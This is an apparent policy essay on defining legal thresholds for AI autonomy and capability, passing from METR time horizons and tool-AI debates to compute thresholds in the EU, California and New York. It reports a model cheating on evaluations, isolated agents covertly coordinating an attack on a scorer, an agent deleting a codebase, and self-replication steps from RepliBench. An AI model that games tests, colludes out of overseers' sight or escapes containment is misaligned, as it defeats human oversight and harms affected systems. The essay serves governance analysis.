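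Some aspects of autonomy are easy to check. For example, AutoGen's setting for human input can be "always", "terminate" or "never". An agent set to "always" requests input after every step, while one set to "never" doesn't wait for anyone once it has started.

Three researchers rated ten applications. Eight got the highest rating for actions, which means they could run any code they wrote, and seven got the highest rating for working without a person in the loop. The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 (0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). But kappa was only 0.30 for actions, where disagreement is a particular problem for a regulator. Developers add their own tools and combine the AutoGen framework with other software, so the framework's code doesn't show everything the agent can do.

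The settings can also be misleading. An agent set to "always" ask for human input may carry on after a delay if the developer has given it an automatic reply. An agent that consults its user may also direct other agents that never do. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools, and they don't think the code alone can answer the question.

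Inspection is cheap and safe, so it would suit a first check of thousands of products. But it requires access to the code, and the customer can change a setting after the inspection.

### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how customers use those settings. Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with its models, many of them in its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. New users automatically approved all actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%.

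Experienced users also interrupt more, which suggests that they are still paying attention. People with about ten sessions' experience interrupted Claude in 5% of its turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. That is plausible, though the figures can't show how closely anyone was watching during the turns they didn't interrupt. A legal test that counted approvals would miss this kind of supervision.

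Humans supervise AI less on harder tasks. In traffic from companies that build on Anthropic's models, humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. Across all tasks, the figure was 73%. These numbers are rough because Claude classified the actions and Anthropic can't see checks that customers make later within their own businesses.

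Most of Claude Code's turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier. The increase didn't jump when new models came out, which Anthropic interprets as a sign that people were choosing to give the agent more autonomy. It calls the gap between what models can handle alone and what users let them do a "deployment overhang". If Anthropic is right, a regulator who looked only at current practice would underestimate what the same models could do under a less cautious user.

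### The time horizon

The best-known measure of what a model can do alone is the *time horizon*, which METR introduced in 2025. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take such a person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that this does not mean the model can run for two hours by itself. A model usually finishes such a task several times faster than a person would.

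METR first measures how long the tasks take people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can with the same instructions as the AI. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. For tasks without valid human times, METR uses an expert's estimate. These make up 29% of tasks, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

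Next, METR puts the model in a scaffold and has it try each task several times, with a program marking each attempt as a success or failure. The original suite had 170 tasks, and the current one has 228. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. METR (2026) gives the formula, which simplifies to:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, p(t) is the model's chance of success, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, t / h is 1 and the chance of success is one half.

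On the original suite, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 289 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%. An 80% chance of success requires (t / h)^β to equal 1/4, so (27 / 289)^β = 1/4 and β is about 0.585. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by 2^0.585, or about 1.5. (In log-odds, the slope is 0.41 per doubling, the natural logarithm of 1.5.) With this β, the formula gives the chance of success at any other task length.

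| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success, Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 90% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

The model's chance of success falls only from 80% on a 27-minute task to 43% on a task of a full working day, which is nearly 18 times as long. METR later found that a fitting mistake had made the curves slightly too flat, so the true decline was probably a little steeper.

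### Where a time horizon would put a legal line

If a law required a licence for any agent with a time horizon of more than an hour, Opus 4.5 would be at almost five times the limit by its 50% horizon but less than half of it by its 80% horizon. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) also notes the wide gap between the two measures. If an agent were equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. That would be 93 minutes for Opus 4.5, but its measured 80% horizon is less than a third of that.

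The choice of success rate also affects when a law would start to cover AI systems. The two horizons for Opus 4.5 differ by a factor of about 11, or 3.4 doublings. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, a law that used the 80% figure would start to cover systems about two years later than one that applied the same threshold to the 50% figure. METR (2026) measured a faster rate since 2024, a doubling every 89 days, which would shorten the delay to about ten months.

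The right success rate depends on the harm. An employer who wants to replace an accountant needs an agent that rarely fails, but a criminal who can attack the same network every night needs only one success, so even the 50% horizon may be too strict a standard. Three independent attempts would raise a 43% chance of success to 81%. In practice, repeated attempts help less because some tasks are beyond a given model. METR found that on tasks that took a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

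The estimates are also imprecise. On the new suite, METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. A legal limit of eight hours, or 480 minutes, would fall well inside that range. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on all the tasks, but 7 hours 11 minutes after METR left out the publicly available ones. Whether it exceeded an eight-hour limit would therefore depend on whether the law let testers use public tasks. METR doubts that cheating explains the difference, since Anthropic said it hadn't trained on those tasks, and suspects that a handful of tasks had a large effect.

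METR also found that a model's 50% horizon can fall when the model improves. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. When METR rescored all those failures as passes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve predicts more success on long tasks. A developer could therefore get its model under a ten-hour limit by making it more reliable on easy tasks. One remedy is to use the same slope for every model, which also predicted results on unseen tasks best in METR's comparison.

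Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, went further and used the data to estimate the shape of the relationship between a task's difficulty and the time it takes a person. They found that, for the AI systems they studied, a half-hour task was not much harder than a two-minute one, so going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 was far easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. A legal line at ten minutes would therefore be a bad idea, since a small improvement could carry a model far past it. The relationship is closer to a straight line at several hours, but METR has fewer tasks of that length. Only 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had successfully timed people on just five of them.

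Horizons also vary enormously between kinds of work. METR (2026) reports that they are similar for mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. At that ratio, a model with a five-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of three to eight minutes for on-screen work. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. A statute would therefore have to name the tasks as well as the number of hours. METR's mix of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks would be a reasonable starting point for a statute aimed at automated AI research or hacking, but a poor guide to whether an agent could run a warehouse.

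Even within software, METR's tasks are more clearly defined than most jobs, with complete instructions and a program that scores the result. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, since someone who already knew the code would be faster.

### Measurements at the edge of the scale

The test can no longer measure the newest models well. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extrapolates the trend to estimate when agents could do a month's or a year's work, follows METR in leaving such models out of the calculation. Nguyen and Fithian wrote in October that Mythos was still the last model on METR's chart. A law with a limit of 40 hours, about a working week, would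 require a measurement that nobody can currently make.

The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June were harder still to interpret, because the model cheated. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. Scored that way, Sol had a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours. When METR counted the cheating attempts as successes, the horizon rose above 270 hours. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (R&D World). METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

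If the legal limit were 40 hours, Sol would fall below it under one rule and above it under the other two. There is a case for each rule. A model that finds the answer key instead of solving the problem hasn't shown that it can do the work, so counting its success would exaggerate its skill. But counting the attempt as a failure could understate what the model would have achieved without cheating. For some purposes, the ability to exploit loopholes is what matters, since someone who wants to break into a network doesn't care whether the agent followed the rules.

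### Carrying on against human wishes

A long horizon shows that a system could do a great deal without supervision, but not that it could escape supervision. METR does use the horizon as indirect evidence of the ability to escape. It judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed a low risk of *rogue replication*, in which a model copies itself and keeps running outside anyone's control, partly because the model's horizon was only 2 hours 42 minutes and it was a small step beyond earlier models. That inference is fair for a weak model, because a system that usually fails at a day's programming will probably struggle to maintain a secret copy of itself. It is much less reassuring for a model whose horizon is somewhere between 11 and 270 hours.

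A more direct approach is RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. RepliBench divides self-replication into the abilities required: obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), installing the copy on another machine, and keeping it running. Models at the time could do many of these tasks, including renting cloud computers and copying weights past simple security, but had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. The Institute concluded that the models did not pose a credible threat of replicating themselves, though they were improving quickly.

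Those results predate every model that METR has rated above ten hours, so they don't show what GPT-6 Astra could do. The method also has limits, because passing each step separately doesn't prove that a model can complete the whole sequence. With an 80% chance at each of four steps and only one attempt, it would succeed 41% of the time. But a real system might retry a failed step or get help from a person, and then the separate scores would underestimate it. Testers can't responsibly let a model spread across the internet, so they have to simulate some of the obstacles.

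A system that can replicate may have no tendency to do so. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes early work on "propensity evaluations", which would examine whether AI systems are likely to take catastrophic actions in practice, rather than whether they are able to. Sol's cheating is a small piece of evidence about propensity, since the model did things its testers had disallowed, but it is little help in predicting whether Sol would resist being switched off. A legislator might reasonably base a ban on ability alone, because a person could instruct a compliant model to copy itself, and further training may change a model's tendencies.

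Limits on an agent's freedom offer only partial protection here. Feng and colleagues worry that an agent with its own goals could gradually persuade bored users to approve riskier actions. Even at level 5, they give the user an emergency off-switch, and Aguirre would license the most autonomous general systems only if they had a switch that nobody could remove. Such a switch stops the copy of the system it is connected to, but not a copy that the system has already installed on a rented server in another country.

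## Do narrow systems stay narrow?

A regulator can only test a system as it exists at the time of the test. If the owner can turn it into an autonomous general system a week later, approval achieves very little. People have argued since at least 2012 about how easy that would be, mostly in terms of *tool AI*, AI designed to inform or assist people rather than act on its own. Aguirre uses the same term for the systems he would allow.

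### A program that only gives directions

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case for tool AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of the organisation now called MIRI. MIRI's researchers expected advanced AI to be an agent with goals, and wanted to work out how to make those goals friendly to people. Karnofsky thought they had overlooked a safer design. His example, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ask for another. The software gains nothing if she takes its advice, so it has no reason to trick her.

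Karnofsky described tools and agents as two sets of instructions with the same first step, which is to calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. A tool then explains the calculation to the user, including what the action would probably lead to and which other actions scored well, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky believed that programmers could nearly always include the explanation step and leave out the execution step. IBM's Watson gave its own answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have displayed its top candidates with a score for each.

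On this account, the gap between tools and agents is real, because a program either contains an instruction to act or doesn't. But turning a tool into an agent takes very little work, because the tool already does the hard part, which is calculating A. A systems administrator who commented on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* described this as routine work, in which you write a program that answers a question and, once it does so reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible.

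Karnofsky partly expected this. Critics had objected that a tool would need to collect data, which is already a kind of action. He answered that the tool could recommend what to collect, and that people could drop some of their reviews once experience showed that those steps worked. That is sensible engineering, but each dropped review brings the tool closer to acting on its own, so it can become an agent without anyone deciding to build one. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code suggest that this happens in practice, since users turn on automatic approval more often as they gain experience.

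Human approval may not mean much even where it remains. Another commenter pointed out that driving directions are easy to judge, but much of the benefit of a very capable system would come from long plans that its users follow without understanding them. A person who carries out 300 steps on a machine's advice without knowing what most of them are for provides little check on it.

### Why people turn tools into agents

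In 2016 the writer Gwern Branwen replied that people would make tools into agents because agents perform better. Part of his argument is economic. Software that needs two seconds per step finishes a 500-step job in about 17 minutes. If a person spends 30 seconds approving each step, the job takes more than four hours longer. Branwen also argued that agents would be better at answering questions, because a system that can choose what to look up and what to learn from will learn more than one that uses only what it is given. A company that sold only tools could then fall behind even in the market for advice.

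In response to the worry about competition, Karnofsky said he thought that anyone who released an agent to get ahead of rivals would be ignoring ordinary caution, and that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This reasoning is close to the case for a capability line. Branwen's argument doesn't refute it, but suggests that voluntary restraint would fail and that a law would face constant commercial pressure.

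Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, doubted that the pressure would lead to general agents. He pictured a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded job, that together could do anything a general agent could, including develop new services. A superb translator, for example, might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but each of its jobs is still to take in one text and return another. Developing new versions would be a separate process, so the product would stay fixed and testers could examine it before release. Drexler accepted that the need for speed would tempt people to hand over tactical decisions in markets and on battlefields. He thought they would have much less reason to hand over strategic decisions, where the stakes are higher and there is time to weigh advice.

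Drexler was right that companies would develop AI centrally and release it in fixed versions. But a translation service today may well run on a general-purpose model that can also write software, in which case the service is narrow only because its owner restricts what customers can ask. The evidence on delegation also counts somewhat against him. Anthropic found less human involvement in the most complex tasks than in the simplest, although a complex task such as writing a compiler is hardly what Drexler meant by a strategic decision.

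Drexler did not claim that bounding each service would make the whole collection safe. He wrote that there is "no bright line between agents and non-agents" and warned that connected services might start to behave like an agent without anybody intending it. They could also help people build dangerous agents on purpose.

### A capable system without goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a system that would be highly intelligent but have no goals. They divide agency into three properties, each a matter of degree: intelligence, *affordances* (the actions available to the system) and *goal-directedness* (a preference for some outcomes over others). They claim that a system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one should prevent most kinds of loss of control.

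Goal-directedness has no direct counterpart in Aguirre's scheme. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities isn't, but it acquires a preference if its designer artificially gives one category twice the weight of another.

The proposed system, *Scientist AI*, has two parts. A world model generates theories to explain the available observations, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Given the theories, each question has one correct probability, so the system should have no room to choose an answer based on its effects. The training data would also distinguish "someone claimed that X" from "X", so that the system could learn from human writing without adopting the writers' aims.

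A prediction can still change what it predicts, as an election forecast might. A commenter on Karnofsky's essay worried in 2012 that a powerful oracle would issue self-fulfilling prophecies because those are the most likely to come true. Bengio and colleagues suggest avoiding this by asking the system about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence.

A year later, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) made the mathematical case in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They require that training never reward the predictor for what happens after people use its answers. They argue that training is then unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident, because such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. If a disaster required 20 underestimates, each with an independent one-in-ten chance, the chance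 of all 20 would be 10⁻²⁰. Real errors would not be independent, so the proof has to assume that dangerous predictors are rare to begin with and that nothing in training favours them.

The predictor would also check its own answers before anyone saw them. Let p₁ be the probability of harm if the system releases an answer and p₀ the probability if it says nothing. The system withholds the answer when

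log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) > α

where α is a limit that people set. If an answer would raise the probability of harm from 1% to 2%, the left side is about 0.70. The system would withhold the answer with α at 0.5 and release it with α at 1.

So far this is mostly theory. Bengio and his colleagues work with LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal. Their 2026 paper gives requirements for preparing the training data but no finished method. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the work as a foundation and proposes experiments to test its assumptions. In late July LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the core components at scale. LawZero's listed research consists of papers, some of which report experiments on existing language models, and doesn't include a working Scientist AI.

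Users could turn even a successful Scientist AI into an agent, which would put it on the prohibited side of a legal line based on autonomy. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that a user could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to reach some goal and have a scaffold carry out the answers. The 2026 proof covers only hidden goals that arise inside the predictor, not deliberate misuse, and Bengio and colleagues say that people could still use the predictor as part of an agent. They want auditable code and a safety check around any such agent, but these safeguards help only if the person running the agent keeps them in place.

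### Four ways over the line

A scaffold is one of at least four ways in which a system could cross a capability line after a regulator had approved it.

| Change after approval | Who could make it | Are the model's weights different? |
|---|---|---|
| A better scaffold | Anyone who can send the model requests | No |
| Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples | The developer, customers it allows to do so, or anyone with the weights | Yes |
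| More computation at run time | The developer, or a customer who chooses a higher setting | No |
| Joining several systems | Anyone who can connect them | No |

If a regulator checked only that the weights on a company's servers matched the ones she had tested, she would detect fine-tuning but miss the other three.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues made an early estimate of these gains in 2023. They measured each gain by how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement, which they called the *compute-equivalent gain*. Most of the methods they surveyed were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A model trained with 4×10²⁴ operations would fall below the 10²⁵ threshold for the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill. With a fivefold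 gain, it would perform like a model trained with 2×10²⁵, twice the threshold, but only on the kinds of task that the improvement helps with. The estimates came from published results on different benchmarks, and gains from several methods don't necessarily multiply.

More recent gains can be just as large. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, a different scaffold or more reasoning effort substantially raised the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra without further training. These results come from one set of games and aren't measured in Davidson's units, so they don't show whether the gains have grown since 2023. Finding a model's strongest configuration, known as elicitation, is the tester's job.

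A scaffold can change how a model behaves as well as what it can do. According to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, language models are often more likely to comply with harmful requests when they work as agents than when they work as chatbots. A safety test of the chatbot would therefore overstate how safe the agent is.

Combined systems are difficult to regulate because each part may deserve approval on its own. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human*, recommends composite systems, in which AI components and ordinary software work together in ways that people can monitor. No component would be close to AGI. Only the whole would be both highly general and highly capable, and it would stay under strict human control. But if a customer removed the human from such a system, it would have all three properties that worry Aguirre: autonomy, generality and capability.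 This would be true even though no component had changed, so an approval would have to cover the assembled system, including the people in it.

### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows what can go wrong when a regulator judges systems one at a time, although the agents involved were not narrow. OpenAI was running about 1,200 of them in a test of hacking ability, and each was supposed to be isolated from the rest. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack, and METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked.

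Whether a line defined for one model would have covered this case depends on what the line measured. ControlAI's draft lists breaking into computer systems as a precursor skill, and a single agent might well have met that description, since OpenAI was testing for this ability. A licence based on a breadth score or a time horizon might also have covered the model. But those measurements would have described one agent working alone, and the regulator could not have learned from them that hundreds of agents could find each other and work on the same target.

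A group of agents is more likely than a single agent to succeed at least once, even if the agents don't cooperate. If each agent had a one-in-200 chance of finding a way into a network, and the chances were independent, 700 agents would have a 97% chance that at least one succeeded. If they can also exchange messages, the successful one can share what it found with the rest.

A legal line that covered groups of AI systems would need to specify how many copies a company may run and how they are connected. It would also need tests of whole groups, which are hard to design because failures between agents often appear unexpectedly and are difficult to reproduce in a laboratory. Narrow systems can fail in groups too. The Singapore Consensus gives the example of a self-driving car that is safe among human drivers but unsafe among other self-driving cars, because those cars don't behave quite as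 people do. Bengio and colleagues also warn that narrow AIs could collude.

The incident also shows that isolation can fail as a safeguard. OpenAI had used it to try to limit what the agents could affect without reducing their abilities. A regulator who had approved the agents because they were isolated would have misjudged what they could affect.

### Dangerous without being general

A line based on generality can also fail in the opposite direction, by exempting dangerous narrow systems. A biological design model proposes proteins or genetic sequences with the properties its user asks for, but it can't plan a project, order equipment or write an email. The argument for targeting systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence is mainly about losing control of them. A person who wants to misuse a narrow system can do the planning and take the actions himself, and may need only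 the system's expertise.

Most definitions in use or in draft would not cover such a model, just as they do not cover a protein-structure predictor, because it works in one domain, produces no language, images or video, and has a scientist in charge. Aguirre addresses the problem most directly by suggesting stricter rules for expert virology systems.

It is hard to say how large this danger is. The Singapore Consensus still lists studies of how much AI helps a would-be attacker among its research priorities. It also lists screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would make misuse harder whatever model the customer had used. At present, a design model is probably most useful to people who are already experts. The protection this gives would weaken if a general assistant could operate the design model for a novice. Two systems that were each below the legal line would then provide together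 what neither could alone.

The simplest approach would be to regulate a few subjects, such as dangerous biology and hacking, separately from generality. The chess engine and the weather model could then operate without approval, while a narrow virology model would need it because of what it is good at.

### Ways of keeping a system limited

The Singapore Consensus, which more than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped write, adopts Aguirre's three properties and lists a way to limit each.

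To limit autonomy, it recommends *sandboxing*, or restricting how an agent can affect the outside world. In July 2025 an agent deleted a software company's entire codebase, which it could not have done without access. But an agent also needs access to fix the code, so customers always have a reason to loosen the restrictions. The Hugging Face incident shows that a sandbox can also fail when its owner wants it to work.

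Developers can limit a model's generality by removing particular abilities. *Machine unlearning* suppresses knowledge in a trained model, for example about biological hazards, but usually makes the model somewhat worse at legitimate tasks. It has worked poorly against people who try to recover the knowledge. The best tamper-resistant methods have withstood only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, which is very little training.

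Leaving a subject out of a model's training data works better than trying to block it after training. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that a model trained without text on biological hazards was more than ten times as resistant to learning the subject through later fine-tuning as models whose safeguards were added after training. Researchers don't yet know which other abilities this works for. It seems least promising for hacking, because a model good at finding and fixing faults in software already knows much of what an attacker needs.

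Both methods make a general model only slightly less general. A model with no knowledge of virology could still write contracts and plan a marketing campaign, so it would be far above any sensible threshold for generality.

The Consensus suggests limiting intelligence by using systems no more capable than the job requires. Many of the questions people ask chatbots are simple, so a weaker, cheaper model would often do. This is evidence that limited systems would be useful, but their safety benefit is less certain, because someone can split a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions and combine the answers.

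### What lasts and what needs supervision

Narrowness is most durable when it comes from how engineers build a system. A chess engine takes in positions and returns moves, and no scaffold will get it to write a phishing email, because it has never learned any language. Changing that would effectively require training a new model. Biological models are somewhat less fixed, since researchers can adapt AlphaFold 3 to related tasks, but they remain within biology. This kind of narrowness needs little supervision to last, but it does not guarantee safety.

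Gaps in a general model's knowledge are less secure. An outsider would need suitable material and a fair amount of training to fill a gap left by filtering the training data, but much less to restore knowledge that developers only suppressed afterwards. The developer can watch for either kind of attempt only until it publishes the model's weights.

When the underlying model is general, limits on its autonomy depend almost entirely on continuing supervision. An approval step, a sandbox, a low effort setting and a rule against connecting agents are all choices about how to run the model, and whoever runs it can change them at any time. The same would be true of Scientist AI, because its lack of autonomy comes from its scaffold, not from the training that leaves it without goals.

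A regulator could therefore exempt a chess engine once, without needing to review it again. But she would have to approve a general model restricted to answering customers' questions for a stated scaffold, effort setting and number of connected copies, and review it again whenever one of these changed.

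## Which thresholds are already in use?

Governments and companies use two kinds of threshold for advanced AI, and neither depends on a general definition of autonomy. Legislators in the European Union, California and New York use training compute to decide which models and developers a law covers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have policies that call for safeguards when a model has particular dangerous abilities, such as hacking.

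### Estimating training compute

The rule of thumb for estimating training compute is

C = 6ND

where C is the compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

Training a model with 110 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (110 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ for systemic risk. A model with 112 billion parameters trained on the same data would be just over it. The formula is too rough to separate those two models, so a developer this close to the threshold would have to count operations more carefully.

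The developer also has to choose the right parameter count, N. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. For training on 14.8 trillion tokens, the smaller figure gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The larger one would give about 6 × 10²⁵ and wrongly put the model over the EU threshold.

### The laws in Europe, California and New York

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold, or of learning that the model will pass it. It must then evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can still argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

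The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, and the number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market. In assessing test results, the Commission can consider how well the model adapts to new tasks, which tools it can use and its "level of autonomy".

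Annex XIII sets no scale or threshold for autonomy. This is workable because autonomy is only one factor in the Commission's decision, and a model can qualify without it. A criminal ban on autonomous systems would need to define the term more precisely.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has a higher compute threshold and adds a revenue test. New York's RAISE Act originally combined a compute test with a training-cost test, but amendments brought it close to the Californian law.

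| Law | Compute threshold | Further test | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ operations | The Commission can designate models below the threshold | Since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, including later training | Heavier duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Annual revenue above $500 million | From January 2027 |

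If a company with $2 billion in revenue trained a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the EU would presume that the model posed systemic risk, but neither state law would cover the company. A start-up with $50 million in revenue that used 2 × 10²⁶ operations would exceed every compute threshold. California would require it to publish information about the model and report critical safety incidents, but not to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which only large developers must do. The revenue test spares small firms the extra work, but it also means that developers of identical models can have different duties.

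### Why a fixed number goes out of date

If better algorithms divide the compute needed for a given capability by k each year, that compute falls tenfold in log 10 / log k years. If it falls threefold each year, a capability that once took 10²⁶ operations takes 10²⁵ after about 2.1 years. If it falls sixfold each year, the same drop takes about 1.3 years. A developer could then use a tenth of the compute in California's threshold to build a model as capable as those the state meant to cover.

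Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. Their range for the halving time was five to 14 months, so a tenfold reduction could take from about 1.4 to 3.9 years. A legislator who sets a suitable compute threshold now can't be confident that it will still be suitable at the end of a parliamentary term.

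Developers are also using more compute. According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the compute used to train frontier systems doubles about every six months, or quadruples each year. If the largest training run today took 10²⁵ operations, the largest in two years would take 16 times as many. A threshold of 10²⁵ would then cover many models well behind the most advanced. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU threshold to 10²⁶ and review it periodically.

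The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities is relative, so the EU has a reason to raise its threshold as training runs grow. But a legislator who wants to prevent a particular dangerous capability would have to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for that capability falls threefold each year, a training limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to drop to about 3.3 × 10²³ after one year to give the same protection.

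Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the EU threshold without a new Act. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year, but only legislators can change the statutory definition.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests using broad capability tests to decide when to move the threshold. For example, suppose the best model trained with 10²⁵ operations scores 60 on a set of tests. If a later model scores 60 with only 4 × 10²⁴, regulators could lower the threshold to that figure. This is better than waiting for the threshold to become obviously wrong, but regulators would learn about the improvement only after somebody had trained the more efficient model. The paper leaves open which tests to use, and it recommends a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

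### Is compute still a useful proxy?

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the main case for using compute. Compute tends to rise with capability, developers can estimate it before training, and outsiders can in principle check it. Developers who use less compute to stay under a threshold may also end up with a worse model. Because large training runs are expensive, a high threshold exempts most small developers and academics.

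Al Ramiah and colleagues add that capability tests can miss dangers nobody thought to test for. A regulator can apply a compute threshold without identifying the danger first, which matters most to people who want to stop a model from being built. The laws rely on companies to report how much compute they used, and Ansari finds no independent technical mechanism for verifying those reports in the EU, the US or the UK.

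Sara Hooker replied to the case for compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, which much smaller models soon outperformed, including Meta's Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. That Llama model took about a fifth as much compute to train as Falcon. The formula C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, gives about 7.2 × 10²³ operations for Llama, which trained on 15 trillion tokens, and 3.8 × 10²⁴ for Falcon, which trained on 3.5 trillion.

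Hooker also pointed to improvements from later training and run-time computation. She would replace fixed numbers with thresholds that change as the field develops, and would combine compute with other measures of risk. Heim and Koessler want to use compute only as a first filter, so they and Hooker disagree mostly about whether a fixed number is good enough even for that.

Reasoning models have since strengthened Hooker's argument. Much of their improvement comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) acknowledges that reasoning advances can produce new capabilities with less training than earlier methods needed. California's definition counts the computation used for reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. But none of the three laws limits computation at run time, which accounted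 for large differences in GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3.

METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that a faster increase in training compute was not the cause, so a regulator who tracked only compute would have missed the acceleration.

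Compute is therefore becoming a worse guide to what a particular model can do, which is what the companies' thresholds try to capture directly.

### How companies define a dangerous capability

OpenAI tracks three areas of capability and sets two levels in each. "High" means a model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. "Critical" means it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. Severe harm is the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

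| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
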